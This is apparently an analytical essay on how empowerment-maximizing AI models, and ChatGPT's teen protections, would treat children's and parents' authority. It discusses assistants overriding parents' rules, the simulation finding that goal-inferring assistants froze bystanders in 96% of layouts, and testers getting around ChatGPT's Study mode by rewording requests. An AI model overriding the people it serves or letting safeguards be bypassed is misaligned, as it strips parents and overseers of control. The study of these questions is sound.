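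Suppose first that the hospital's assistant simply maximizes the boy's goal-based power as an adult. We can take 85% as the chance of remission with the usual drugs and treat remission as surviving to adulthood. Transfusions then raise his chance of attaining each adult plan from 60% to 85%, which adds $2\log_2(0.85/0.60)$, or 1.0 bit, however many plans are on the list. If the alternative treatment has failed and his chances are now 80% with blood and 10% without (invented figures), transfusions add 6 bits, so the assistant recommends them in both cases.

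The boy's faith can enter this calculation through the list of goals. If the list distinguishes a life in which he has received blood from one in which he hasn't, refusing keeps both versions of every plan available and adds 1 bit. Transfusions then lead by only 0.005 bits in the first comparison, but they are still far ahead once the alternative has failed. His actual refusal doesn't affect any of these figures, which would be the same if he were asking for blood.

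If children can decide for themselves from a fixed age of 16, the boy is two months too young and his parents decide. They also refuse blood, so he gets no transfusions at either stage. After his birthday the result would be the same, but the decision would be his. If the assistant decided for everyone under 16, he would get transfusions now and could stop them in two months.

The rule will misjudge some people on both sides of the line, and it uses one age for decisions that call for very different abilities. In *Too Immature to Vote?*, Peto argues from psychological research that people have all the cognitive parts of autonomy by 16, if not earlier. That argument fits voting, which people have weeks to think about, better than a choice made in a panic at midnight. But with a fixed age, nobody has to assess the boy's competence, so nobody can declare him incompetent because they dislike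 his answer. The assistant still needs to know his age, which companies now try to predict.

Under a separate test for each decision, the assistant asks whether the boy fully understands what he is refusing. He may well understand the choice between the two treatments, but once the alternative fails, he also has to understand what dying of leukemia would be like. Ward found that the boy knew he might die but couldn't face how he would die or how much he and his family would suffer. Many adults would also fail this test, but they don't have to take it.

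This design can recognize an unusually mature 13-year-old, but whoever runs the test can make it harder when the child's answer is unwelcome. An assistant with an empowerment objective would have a reason to fail every child whose choice lowered its empowerment score. It could also influence who passes by explaining a treatment well or badly. A developer could reduce these risks by having someone else run the test and by requiring the same level of understanding whether the child says yes or no. Even then, one test might not be enough, since the girl in *Re R* could have passed on one day and failed on another.

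**A gradual weight.** Let $w$ be the weight on the child's expressed choice, rising steadily from 0 at age 6 to 1 at age 18. Let $G$ be the number of bits that overriding the choice would add to the child's power, and let $k$ be the value, also in bits, of following a choice because the child made it. The assistant overrides the child when

$$(1-w)\,G > w\,k$$

At 15 years and 10 months, $w$ is 0.82. If $k$ is 1 bit, the assistant follows the boy's refusal when transfusions would add 1 bit and overrides it when they would add 6 bits. It would follow his refusal from about age 12 in the first situation, but only from about 16 years and 3 months in the second.

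| Design | Choosing between the two treatments | After the alternative has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Power as an adult, with no special rule | Transfusions | Transfusions |
| Fixed age of 16, with parents deciding below it | No transfusions | No transfusions |
| Test for each decision | His choice, if he understands both treatments | His choice, if he understands how he would die |
| Gradual weight, with $k = 1$ | No transfusions | Transfusions |

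Only the gradual design reproduces the actual case, in which the hospital first respected the refusal and the court later overrode it. It also comes closest to the principle of evolving capacities. But the result depends heavily on $k$, and no medical evidence could show which value is right. If $k$ were 0.2 bits, the assistant would insist on transfusions from the start. If $k$ were 1.5 bits, it would let the boy refuse them even after the alternative failed.

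The weight also depends only on age, so a passing whim counts as much as a conviction the boy has held for years. A developer could make it depend on his understanding as well, but would then need a test of understanding and would have to deal with that test's problems. Because the weight stays below 1 until he turns 18, the assistant could override him at any age before then if it expected enough harm. An assistant that overestimated dangers would leave him with very little say.

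### Predicting mistakes

All three designs could use a model of how people fall short of perfect rationality, like the one in Heitzig and Potham's proposal. It might predict that a 15-year-old will misjudge the odds, refuse in front of his parents what he would accept in private, or change his mind overnight. The assistant could then explain the odds again, suggest a private conversation with a doctor, or ask him again the next day. For the girl in *Re R*, the model might predict when she would be well enough to decide. A good model would also improve the estimate of $G$.

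A more accurate model can't give the boy standing to decide, meaning the right to have his choice followed because it is his. Even if the model rated his reasoning as equal to the best adult's, the simple calculation would still recommend transfusions, because they raise his chance of living. If it rated a 40-year-old man's reasoning below the boy's, English law would still let the man refuse blood, even for foolish reasons, as long as he had the capacity to decide. Greater accuracy wouldn't bring either result closer to the law, because error rates don't determine who may decide.

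After the boy in the 1990 case turned 18, he refused further transfusions and died. When he was 15, a good model might have predicted that he would keep his faith. Ward could have taken that prediction as a reason to respect the boy's refusal at once, since his adult self would agree with it, or equally as a reason to give him a few more years to reconsider.

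## Parent and child in one objective: would the assistant override the parents?

The boy who refused blood had his parents' support. In a home with an assistant, parent and child will more often disagree, usually over something smaller. Suppose a father allows no television on school nights, his eight-year-old daughter wants to watch some, and the assistant controls the television. It can serve one of them and ignore the other, or it can combine everyone's power in a single score.

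### Serving one person in a shared space

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied assistants that serve one person, the user, in a space shared with someone else, the bystander. They call the bystander's loss of influence *bystander disempowerment*, and they measure it by comparing two assistants in the same setting:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

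$J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps discounted. If $D_B$ is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Empowerment depends on what the bystander's own actions change, not on how pleasant the result is. A child who gets spaghetti whichever dish she asks for has no control over dinner, even if she likes spaghetti.

The experiments used simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, where the user and the bystander each walked toward goal squares. One kind of assistant learned to raise the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither took the bystander into account. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistants disempowered the bystander, in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

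| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ clearly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze her to remove it. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

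These percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, but not how much she lost. We'd expect a rate of roughly 50% if helping the user hurt the bystander about as often as it helped her. The random reference is also a low standard, since an assistant that acts at random and can freeze people will presumably freeze the bystander now and then. The 27% might be higher compared with an assistant that did nothing, but these caveats don't easily explain the 96%.

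Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. Some of an assistant's actions help the user and hurt the bystander. If the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the bystander loses more from them than she gains from the rest of its behavior, then it disempowers her. The theorem does little more than add up her gains and losses, but it does place the cause in the assistant's choices, since a layout may offer many chances to hurt the bystander that a well-designed assistant may never take.

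The assistants hurt bystanders in several ways. One stayed on the bystander's goal square. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goals never appeared there, so freeing her wouldn't have helped the user.

### The same experiment with a family in it

Yang and colleagues did not study families, but a father and daughter can fill the two human roles in either order.

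If a father who works from home is the user, his daughter is a bystander. When she interrupts him, an assistant that infers he wants to finish a report might keep her in front of cartoons all afternoon, which is the domestic version of freezing her. Neglect seems more likely than interference, however. For example, if her paints are on a high shelf and he never needs them, the assistant would never get them down for her.

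If the daughter is the user, the assistant turns the television back on after her father turns it off. His decision used to determine whether it stayed on, but now it stays on either way, so he has lost one bit of control over it. Parental authority consists largely of this kind of control, so an assistant that helps a child get around her father's rules disempowers him almost by definition. Disempowering a parent isn't always wrong. A good assistant would reduce the influence of a father who locks his daughter in a cupboard, but the empowerment measure treats that loss the same as the loss of control over the television.

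The simulation differs from a family in other ways. A child depends on her father for meals and for much of what she will be able to do as an adult, while the two people in the grid don't need each other. The simulated bystander also never adapts, but a father might unplug the assistant if his rules stopped working.

The choice of reference matters even more in a home than in a grid. The natural reference is the same home without an assistant, where the father's rules already apply. Compared with that, an assistant that only helps him enforce his rules reduces his daughter's empowerment only slightly, however strict they are.

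### Ten bits for the father, three for the daughter

As a preliminary remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The user did worse at reaching goals and the bystander did better. The sum weights both people equally, but Yang and colleagues note that whom an assistant should put first is an open question.

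Heitzig and Potham derive the weights from general conditions. Their formula for the power of a group at one moment is:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

$I_h$ is the power of person $h$ in bits, and $\xi$, which must be above zero, sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the people with the least power. Suppose $\xi$ is 1, the father has 10 bits and the daughter has 3. His term in the sum is about 0.001 and hers is 0.125, so $P$ is 2.99 and depends almost entirely on her power.

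If the assistant raises her to 4 bits, $P$ stays the same even if her father falls to 3.98. The assistant could therefore cut his sure options from 1,024 to 16 to raise hers from 8 to 16 without lowering $P$. A smaller $\xi$ makes the exchange less drastic, but she always counts for more than he does.

| How the assistant combines their power | Lowest level for the father that her extra bit could justify | In sure options, down from 1,024 |
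|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of bits | 9.0 bits | 512 |
| $\xi = 0.1$ | 8.5 bits | 365 |
| $\xi = 0.5$ | 5.8 bits | 55 |
| $\xi = 1$ | 4.0 bits | 16 |
| $\xi = 2$ | 3.2 bits | 9 |

Two of Heitzig and Potham's conditions produce this result. One is anonymity, which requires $P$ to depend only on how much power people have, not on who has it. If father and daughter swapped scores, $P$ would be the same, so being her father gives him no special standing.

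Inequality aversion requires $P$ to rise whenever power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. In most homes the youngest person has the least power, so the assistant puts the children first and does little for the adults.

Another condition, limited trade-off, can replace inequality aversion in the proof. Under this condition, some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. The resulting formula is stricter still when the other person is more powerful. $P$ falls if the daughter loses one of her eight options, even if her father becomes all-powerful.

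In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham set $\xi$ at 1 so that an assistant would have no reason to take away somebody's last choice between two things to benefit one other person. They compare this to minimal individual rights. In the later paper, they concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they want it because they mainly worry about people losing power.

That is a good reason to protect adults. An adult with 3 bits among neighbors with 10 has probably suffered some misfortune, such as prison or severe poverty, whereas the daughter has 3 bits because she is eight.

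The assistant could allow for this by using the variant that works out each person's lifetime power before comparing people. Suppose the daughter will have 3 bits of power for ten more years and then 10 bits for fifty, while her father will have 10 bits for forty. With no discount and all settings at 1, the gap between them shrinks only from 7 bits to about 5, because smoothing over time gives so much weight to her weakest years.

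### Other decisions the formula would take from parents

Parents usually want to favor their own children, and anonymity rules that out too. If the neighbors' son has 2 bits, an extra bit for him reduces the sum twice as much as an extra bit for the daughter. An assistant serving the whole street would spend the evening tutoring him, even if her father had other plans. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift would partly approve. In a reply to critics, they say that parents have only a limited right to confer advantages on their children (Brighouse and Swift 2015), but they don't propose giving one child's tutoring to another.

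Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to divide resources equally between two people who turn them into power at the same steady rate. A child gets less power from money than an adult does, which can lead the assistant to give the child more of it. Suppose each $100 brings the father 2 bits of power and the daughter 1, and neither has any power without money. With $\xi$ at 1, the best division of $1,000 gives the daughter about $633 and the father $367. But if money brought her almost no power, the assistant would give her none.

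An assistant that followed the formula literally would have a reason to discourage a couple from having a child. If the parents have 10 bits each, their $P$ is 9. A newborn with no power lowers it to just under zero. Because every person with limited power adds to the sum, $P$ never returns to 9 unless the parents become more powerful. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large contexts, but this one arises in a family of three.

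### What might restrain the assistant

These calculations cover a single moment, but the assistant is supposed to look further ahead. A father with 4 bits of empowerment can't earn much, drive his daughter to swimming or teach her anything he needs equipment for. If the assistant's model includes these effects, reducing his empowerment also reduces the empowerment it expects her to have as an adult.

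How much this protects him depends on how the assistant adds up power over time. Suppose overriding his rules would raise her power from 3 bits to 4 for the ten years until she is eighteen, and lower his from 10 to 8. She then has fifty years as an adult, with 10 bits if nothing goes wrong, and his power in those years is the same either way. If all years count equally and all settings are 1, an assistant using the smoothed formula would override him unless doing so would cut her adult power below about 6.3 bits, or from 1,024 sure options to fewer than about 78. An assistant that added up everyone's bits would leave his rules alone even if overriding them did her no later harm, because he would lose twice as much as she gained.

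Social norms may help the father more. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to follow norms that generally help people attain their goals, because people plan around those norms. Teachers, grandparents and other children's parents all rely on the father to decide when his daughter comes home, so an assistant that let her stay out would upset their plans. But hardly anyone outside the house plans around whether she watches television, so this reasoning protects him least in private matters, where parents probably expect the most freedom. The prediction that the assistant would follow such norms is also a hypothesis without formal analysis.

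The assistant also maximizes only softly, meaning that it sometimes chooses the lower-scoring action. If overriding the father scores $d$ bits higher in the long run than obeying him, the assistant is $2^{\beta d}$ times as likely to override him, where $\beta$ sets how strictly it follows the score. With the $\beta$ of 5 that Heitzig and Potham used in a 2025 simulation, an advantage of 0.1 bits makes overriding 1.4 times as likely as obeying, and an advantage of 1 bit makes it 32 times as likely. Softness therefore matters only in close cases, where it makes the assistant unpredictable but not deferential. A father would find it hard to enforce a rule consistently in those cases.

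Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power. Most of what parents do influences their child's power. A father can raise his daughter's power by teaching her to cook, or lower it by forbidding her to leave the house. A sufficiently detailed model could include both effects, but nobody has worked out how the assistant would treat a person whose influence over someone else is partly harmful and partly indispensable.

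### Why parents should have authority at all

Even philosophers who think parents have less authority than most people suppose give them some rights over their children that anonymity takes away. Swift's *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* sets out one such view, which he developed with Brighouse. On this view, parents should raise children, instead of state institutions or communes, because children need a close relationship with a few particular adults who both love them and have authority over them. A child learns self-control and consideration for others largely by identifying with such adults. Parents have whatever rights over a child this relationship requires, but no others simply because they are her parents.

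Swift therefore partly agrees with the formula. Losing control over his daughter does not in itself wrong the father, because his authority exists for her sake. But the relationship needs room for parents to act spontaneously and on their own judgment, without somebody monitoring every decision. Swift imagines a parent who takes every supper and bedtime story from an official manual, and doubts that a child would come to identify with that parent. Even if its corrections were always right, an assistant that corrected the father whenever it could add a fraction of a bit of empowerment would turn him into such a parent.

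An empowerment objective could count some of this damage. If the model predicts that children with respected parents become more self-controlled adults, then undermining the father would reduce his daughter's predicted empowerment. The objective would still omit whatever father and daughter enjoy about their relationship for its own sake. Swift also treats parents' rights as constraints, which others must respect even when ignoring them would produce somewhat better results. A father who allows no television is using ordinary discretion, so on this view the assistant should not interfere, even if it has correctly calculated that his daughter would gain one bit of empowerment.

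Swift also considers robots that could raise children as well as parents do, or a little better. He thinks it would still be reasonable to keep parenting, because looking after a child who needs you contributes something distinctive to an adult's life. The formula gives that loss almost no weight. With $\xi$ at 1, it would score the robots higher if they gave the daughter 1% more options, even if giving up parenthood halved her father's options.

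The right Swift defends has limits, though Brighouse and Swift acknowledge in *Family Values Reconsidered* that they have been somewhat unclear about where those limits lie. *What Justifies the Family*, a review of their book in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports that they regard some shaping of children's values as inherent in the parent-child relationship and insist only that the child acquire a measure of autonomy. Swift's own article is stricter. It allows a family to say grace before dinner, since parents who hid their beliefs would be withholding themselves from their children. But it holds that parents exceed their authority if they deliberately try to influence a child's religious views, even if she can still think for herself.

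### Enrolling a child in her parents' convictions

In *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, the political philosopher Matthew Clayton (2013) argues for a similar limit by comparing parents with the state. Nobody chooses the state or the family she is born into, and both can force her to do things. Many liberals think a state should not promote one religion, because citizens who reject it would then live under rules they can't endorse. Clayton thinks the same restraint binds parents, so they may not "enrol" a child in a religion, which includes baptizing her, encouraging her to pray and trying to make her believe. The rule also applies to atheists who encourage a young child to reject religion, and to parents who set out to choose a child's occupation.

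One objection is that a citizen has convictions that the state can violate, while a four-year-old has none. Clayton answers that she will have some later. People who think freely disagree about religion, so parents can't predict what she will believe, and she may look back and reject what they did. Since they can raise her well without enrolling her in a religion, they have a strong reason not to take that risk.

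She might equally look back and wish her parents had raised her in the faith. Clayton can reply that this disappointment is different, because nobody made her serve an aim she rejects. That reply may not satisfy a woman who feels she missed the only years when belief would have come easily.

Other philosophers resist the comparison with the state. Christina Cameron denies that standards for justifying political power apply between parents and children. *Parental education and public reason* (2013) defends a middle position, that political arrangements for children's upbringing must meet such standards but parents may still enrol their children. Clayton's book *Independence for Children* (2025) extends his argument and holds that adults owe a child an upbringing from which she will not later feel alienated.

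Clayton's argument and the formula lead to different conclusions about both the television and the church. If a father raises his daughter as a believer and she remains just as able to live in other ways, her power doesn't fall, so the assistant has no reason to object, even though Clayton forbids raising her this way. The television rule reduces her options every evening, so the assistant has a reason to override it, although Clayton's argument provides no grounds for condemning it.

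Clayton's argument also counts against the assistant. A child chooses neither her parents nor the machine in her home, and the machine may have considerable power over her. If it steers her away from church because believers score lower on its list of goals, it does what Clayton condemns the resolute atheist for doing. Encouraging her to maximize her options could also be a kind of enrollment, since she may grow up to think that commitment matters more than having options.

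Clayton wants adults to develop a child's ability to choose and pursue her own aims, but he treats this as a threshold, while an empowerment objective has no stopping point. In his view, once two people have enough ability to run their own lives, being better at mathematics and languages doesn't make one more independent than the other.

### Three remedies

To keep an empowerment objective but protect parents, a developer would have to decide what counts as an override. An assistant can refuse to help a father lock the front door, tell his daughter that the door is unlocked, or unlock it against his instructions. Refusing leaves him free to lock it himself, so it interferes with him far less than the other two.

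The simplest remedy is to give parents the authority to decide, as existing parental controls on chatbots partly do. The assistant then raises the daughter's power only in ways her father permits. This protects the discretion that Swift values and lets the assistant offer advice. But it gives a cruel or foolish father a very capable helper, which worsens the problem Yang and colleagues found with assistants that serve one person.

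A developer could add Heitzig and Potham's constraint that long-term human power must not fall below its starting level. This is a sensible minimum for adults but far too weak for a child, whose power ought to grow. An assistant could satisfy the constraint while helping a father keep his daughter at an eight-year-old's level of control until she was fifty.

**A floor that rises with age** would fix this. The father decides as long as the assistant expects his daughter to have at least a minimum level of control, say 8 bits, at eighteen. Suppose she would have 10 bits under the television rule, 9.8 if he also took her to church every Sunday, and 5 if he never let her learn to read. The assistant would step in only if he kept her from learning to read. This resembles Clayton's threshold for independence and leaves parents a lot of freedom, because they don't have to raise the most powerful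 adult they can.

No single floor suits every child. A girl with a severe disability might never reach 8 bits whatever anyone did, and the assistant would then treat her parents as failing from the day she was born. The developer could instead require some fraction of what each child could attain. That would be fairer to her parents, but it would give the parents of a gifted child less freedom than other parents. A count in bits would also let parents offset one serious loss with many small gains, so the developer would probably have to require a few specific abilities, such as reading, regardless of the total.

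An assistant could also leave it to people to override parents. If it believed that a father was seriously harming his daughter's future, it would tell a teacher, a doctor or a child-protection agency, and they would decide whether to act. Courts already overrule parents, as the cases on schooling and blood transfusions show. A father can answer an accusation in court and appeal the ruling, which he couldn't do if the assistant overrode him because of the discount factor in its objective.

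Referral has a problem: the assistant must monitor families at home and report on them. Suppose assistants watch over a million children, 1% of whom are in serious trouble. If the assistants detect 90% of these cases and wrongly report 2% of the other families, they make 9,000 correct reports and 19,800 false ones. More than two-thirds of the reported families would have done nothing seriously wrong, and the families who weren't reported would know that a machine was assessing them. Swift thinks a good relationship can't survive this kind of monitoring. A parent might respond by switching the assistant off, which would also end any help it gave the child.

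Human institutions can protect children without watching their homes. In a pamphlet on faith schools, Clayton, Mason, Swift and colleagues propose banning instruction in a particular faith in state-funded schools and entitling every child to an adequate civic, religious and ethical education. A girl whose father tells her there is only one true religion would then hear about others at school, and nobody would have to report him. The proposal does nothing about a locked cupboard, and it helps only children who go to school.

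The table gives each design's result for three of the father's decisions. The results are based on the assumptions that the daughter will have nearly as much power in adulthood with the television rule and church as without them, and that weekly church slightly reduces her control now.

| Design | No television on school nights | Church every Sunday | Never learning to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the father alone | Obeys him | Obeys him | Obeys him |
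| Serves the daughter alone | Overrides him | Overrides him | Overrides him |
| Maximizes everyone's power, with $\xi = 1$ | Usually overrides him | Usually overrides him | Overrides him |
| Parents decide | Obeys him | Obeys him | Obeys him |
| Parents decide above a rising floor | Obeys him | Obeys him | Overrides him |
| Refers serious cases to people | Obeys him | Obeys him | Reports him |

The floor and referral work better together. Below the floor, the assistant could refuse to help the father and report him, but leave any further action to people who can hear his side. Setting the floor low would keep false reports rare, but the assistant would miss some children whose parents are doing moderate harm. Immediate danger needs a separate rule, because a child locked in a cupboard can't wait for a hearing. In that case the assistant should open the door if it can and call for help, as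 a neighbor would.

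## Teenagers' chatbot accounts: what assistants in use do about parents

Companies that offer chatbots to teenagers have already had to decide how much authority to leave to parents, although nobody has built an assistant that maximizes a family's power. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most useful example, because many children use it and OpenAI has published its rules in some detail. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports a 2026 survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot and 40% mentioned ChatGPT, far more than mentioned any other. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from the age of 13.

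### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and calls for maximizing users' autonomy where this is safe and feasible. "Empower" has its everyday meaning here, not the technical meaning it has in an empowerment objective. OpenAI considers goals like these too broad to settle a conflict between helping someone and preventing harm, according to a copy of a later version on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers. The model is supposed to follow specific instructions instead, ranked by where they come from.

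OpenAI ranks root rules first, and nobody can override them. System rules come second. Only OpenAI can issue these, and it can vary them with the user's age. Instructions from developers who build products on the model come third, followed by the user's instructions and then by defaults that give way to context. Parents have no rank of their own. If a mother picks up her son's phone and tells ChatGPT to stop helping him with essays, her message has the same authority as his, and he can cancel it with his next one.

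In December 2025, OpenAI added four commitments for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025): to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage them to seek support offline, to treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. Three months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had written in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that the company puts safety ahead of both privacy and freedom for teenagers. For example, ChatGPT should flirt with an adult who asks it to, but not with a 16-year-old. Altman acknowledged that the three principles conflict and that some people would disagree with how OpenAI resolved the conflict.

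The same difference appears in OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a short comparison of the rules for adults and teenagers. The model's instructions for adults balance safety, helpfulness and autonomy. The entry for teenagers adds safeguards and doesn't mention autonomy.

The safety concerns in these rules are fairly specific. The model should take extra care over self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, eating disorders, and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The list doesn't include decisions that merely upset a teenager's parents.

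### Guessing a user's age

The rules for teenagers apply only if ChatGPT treats an account as a teenager's. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to predict users' ages (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The software uses information such as the topics a person discusses, the times of day she is active and how long she has had the account (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). Its prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by sending a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that deletes the image within seven days.

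Altman promised that OpenAI would apply the teenage rules when unsure of a user's age. Adults would then bear most of the burden of errors, which is sensible because an adult has a reason to report the mistake and a 15-year-old who gets an adult account usually doesn't.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, found errors in the other direction. Its testers registered some accounts with an adult age and used them repeatedly over many days. None of these accounts switched to the teenage version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The software might do better with real children, since adult testers may not use a chatbot at the hours or in the ways that a 13-year-old does. But acting on a plainly stated age shouldn't take much prediction, and when OpenAI launched the current teenage version in August, it promised in *Introducing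 ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that people who state an age from 13 to 17 will go into it automatically.

### What a parent can change

Parents get controls over their child's ChatGPT account by linking it to their own, an option OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Either the parent or the child can send the invitation, and the other has to accept. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes what each can do once the accounts are linked.

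| | Parent | Teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Can't read them | Decides whether to show them to anyone |
| Hours when ChatGPT is unavailable | Sets them | Can't change them while linked |
| Voice, image generation, memory, web browsing by the assistant | Can switch each off | Can't switch them back on while linked |
| Filter for sensitive content | May be able to switch it off | Can't switch it off |
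| OpenAI's other protections for teenagers | Can't remove them | Can't remove them |
| The link itself | Can end it at any time | Can end it at any time, but the parent is notified |

Parents therefore control particular features, and OpenAI controls the rest. A father who thinks his 17-year-old is ready for an adult account can't give her one. He can switch off one filter, but the other protections stay until ChatGPT identifies her as an adult. If it does so too early, he can't correct the mistake himself. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that only the teenager can verify her age, so he has to persuade her to do it even though she would have less freedom afterward.

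A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their ChatGPT accounts, but either can unlink them alone. A girl who dislikes her quiet hours can end them in a minute by unlinking, though her parents will find out. What happens next depends on their authority outside ChatGPT, such as whether they pay for her phone. This seems reasonable for a 17-year-old but less obviously right for a 13-year-old, who has the same power to unlink.

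The rules resemble the fixed ages in English medical law more than a test of what a particular teenager understands. They treat ages 13 to 17 as one category, and parental control ends all at once when ChatGPT identifies a linked user as 18 or older. ChatGPT then notifies the parent and the user, ends the connection, and gives the user control of all the settings. Parents can make the change more gradual by relaxing the controls as their child grows up, which is roughly what they should do under the UN Convention's principle of evolving capacities, but the product doesn't require them to.

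OpenAI divides authority between parents and teenagers finely in some areas, such as health information. Eligible American teenagers can connect medical records to ChatGPT and choose which ones to connect. A linked parent can switch this feature off, which deletes the synced data, but can't see the data or the conversations about it. Teenagers can also still ask general health questions, including ones they don't want their parents to know about.

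### Homework and the answer button

A parent can also make ChatGPT start new conversations in Study mode, which gives hints and asks questions instead of solving the problem. This kind of help avoided the drop in exam scores in the Turkish experiment. But Study mode is only a default. When the institute's testers asked for finished homework during study hours on a 13-year-old's account, 43% of the responses included a menu with the option "Show me the answer". The testers could also leave Study mode by slightly editing their message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

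With Study mode off, ChatGPT suggested it in 91% of the institute's runs but still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, up from about 80% of runs before the teenage version came out. The testers were trying to get answers, so these figures show what a determined pupil can get, though many pupils may accept the hints.

OpenAI defends the menu by saying it gives teenagers agency over how they learn. The 17-year-old musician who only wants to finish her last mathematics assignment would agree. But the same menu is available to a 13-year-old who has years of mathematics ahead of him and whose parents thought they had scheduled an hour of tutoring. In this case OpenAI has put present control ahead of eventual control, even though the launch announcement promised an AI that would support learning and "not shortcut it".

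### What sets off an alert

OpenAI alerts a linked parent when trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm or behavior that may indicate an eating disorder, and when it closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert names the type of concern but includes none of the conversation. OpenAI's *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the Finnish edition of the original announcement, explains that the company would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent.

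This is a form of referral to the parents. It works well when a teenager is hiding her distress from a loving family, but badly when the family is causing that distress. The help page lists no exception for cases where a parent is the danger.

Altman wrote that OpenAI originally planned to try to contact the parents of any user under 18 who was having suicidal thoughts, and to contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. The current parental alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts, and many parents may never have considered doing so. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% use AI, while more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

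The institute tested the alerts in two ways. First, it created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations of up to an hour in which the supposed teenager openly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No alert arrived. Second, it ran a much longer series of tests on two other accounts, one before the August launch and one after. These tests used 1,440 prompts, 792 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to call for crisis resources. The two accounts produced four alerts in total. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two after the launch came within an hour.

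The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious any one conversation is. That would explain the results, but the accounts also differed in other ways. OpenAI replied that alerts become available only about three hours after linking, and some of the new accounts hadn't been linked that long. The new accounts were also on ChatGPT's free plan, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid. Still, some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and produced no alerts, so a parent can't assume that a teenager is fine because no alert has come.

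One of the invented teenagers in the first test had an abusive father. The institute counted the missing alert in her case as a failure like the others, although alerting him could have put her in more danger. A better system would need someone other than the abusive parent to alert in such cases.

ChatGPT's own replies matter more in a crisis, because they reach the teenager at once, whether or not a parent has linked an account. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that, after the launch, ChatGPT failed to point to a crisis line, a professional or other medical help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. It found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. The assessment discloses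 that the institute's funders include the makers of some of the products it evaluates, though the institute keeps editorial control.

### Whether parents should have more control

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that voluntary measures like OpenAI's have failed. Burtell and Thayer (2026), in *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, propose requiring companies with large AI products to set up a custodial account, linked to a parent, for each child who uses them. Parents would have the final say on how the child uses the product. They could choose weekly summaries of the child's conversations or immediate alerts, and could set limits by typing them in ordinary language. Companies would also have to report quarterly on what risks to children they had found, how often those risks occurred and how well their safeguards worked.

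Burtell and Thayer rely largely on allegations made in lawsuits. In one lawsuit, the Texan parents of an autistic teenager, J.F., had banned social media and blocked apps rated above 12+. The companion service Character.AI was rated 12+, so he was able to download it at 15 without their knowledge. When he stopped talking and began losing weight, they searched his phone and found nothing. They later discovered that chatbots had been encouraging him to hurt himself and turning him against them. In another case, according to the family's complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged more than 300 messages from 16-year-old Adam Raine as self-harm content, and nobody told his parents. He died in April 2025, five months before OpenAI introduced parental controls.

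These cases strongly support telling parents that their child is using a chatbot and warning them when something is badly wrong. They are weaker evidence for letting parents follow ordinary conversations. J.F.'s parents would have learned a great deal just from knowing that the account existed, and one alert might have been enough for the Raines.

Burtell and Thayer also want alerts for particular words, including "anxiety", "sex" and "murder". A pupil who asked for help with an essay on the murder in *Macbeth* would set one off. Parents who got several such false alarms a week would probably stop reading the alerts and miss a serious one.

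The interests that Dailey and Rosenbury list can support leaving teenagers some privacy, as can Swift's worry about monitoring, though his concern was with parents being monitored. A developmental argument, similar to the one about practice on the stairs, also supports privacy. Teenagers learn to judge advice partly by seeking it and sometimes finding it bad, and a teenager who knows that her mother gets a weekly summary will ask fewer questions. She is likely to drop the embarrassing ones first, and those may be the questions for which she most needs reliable answers.

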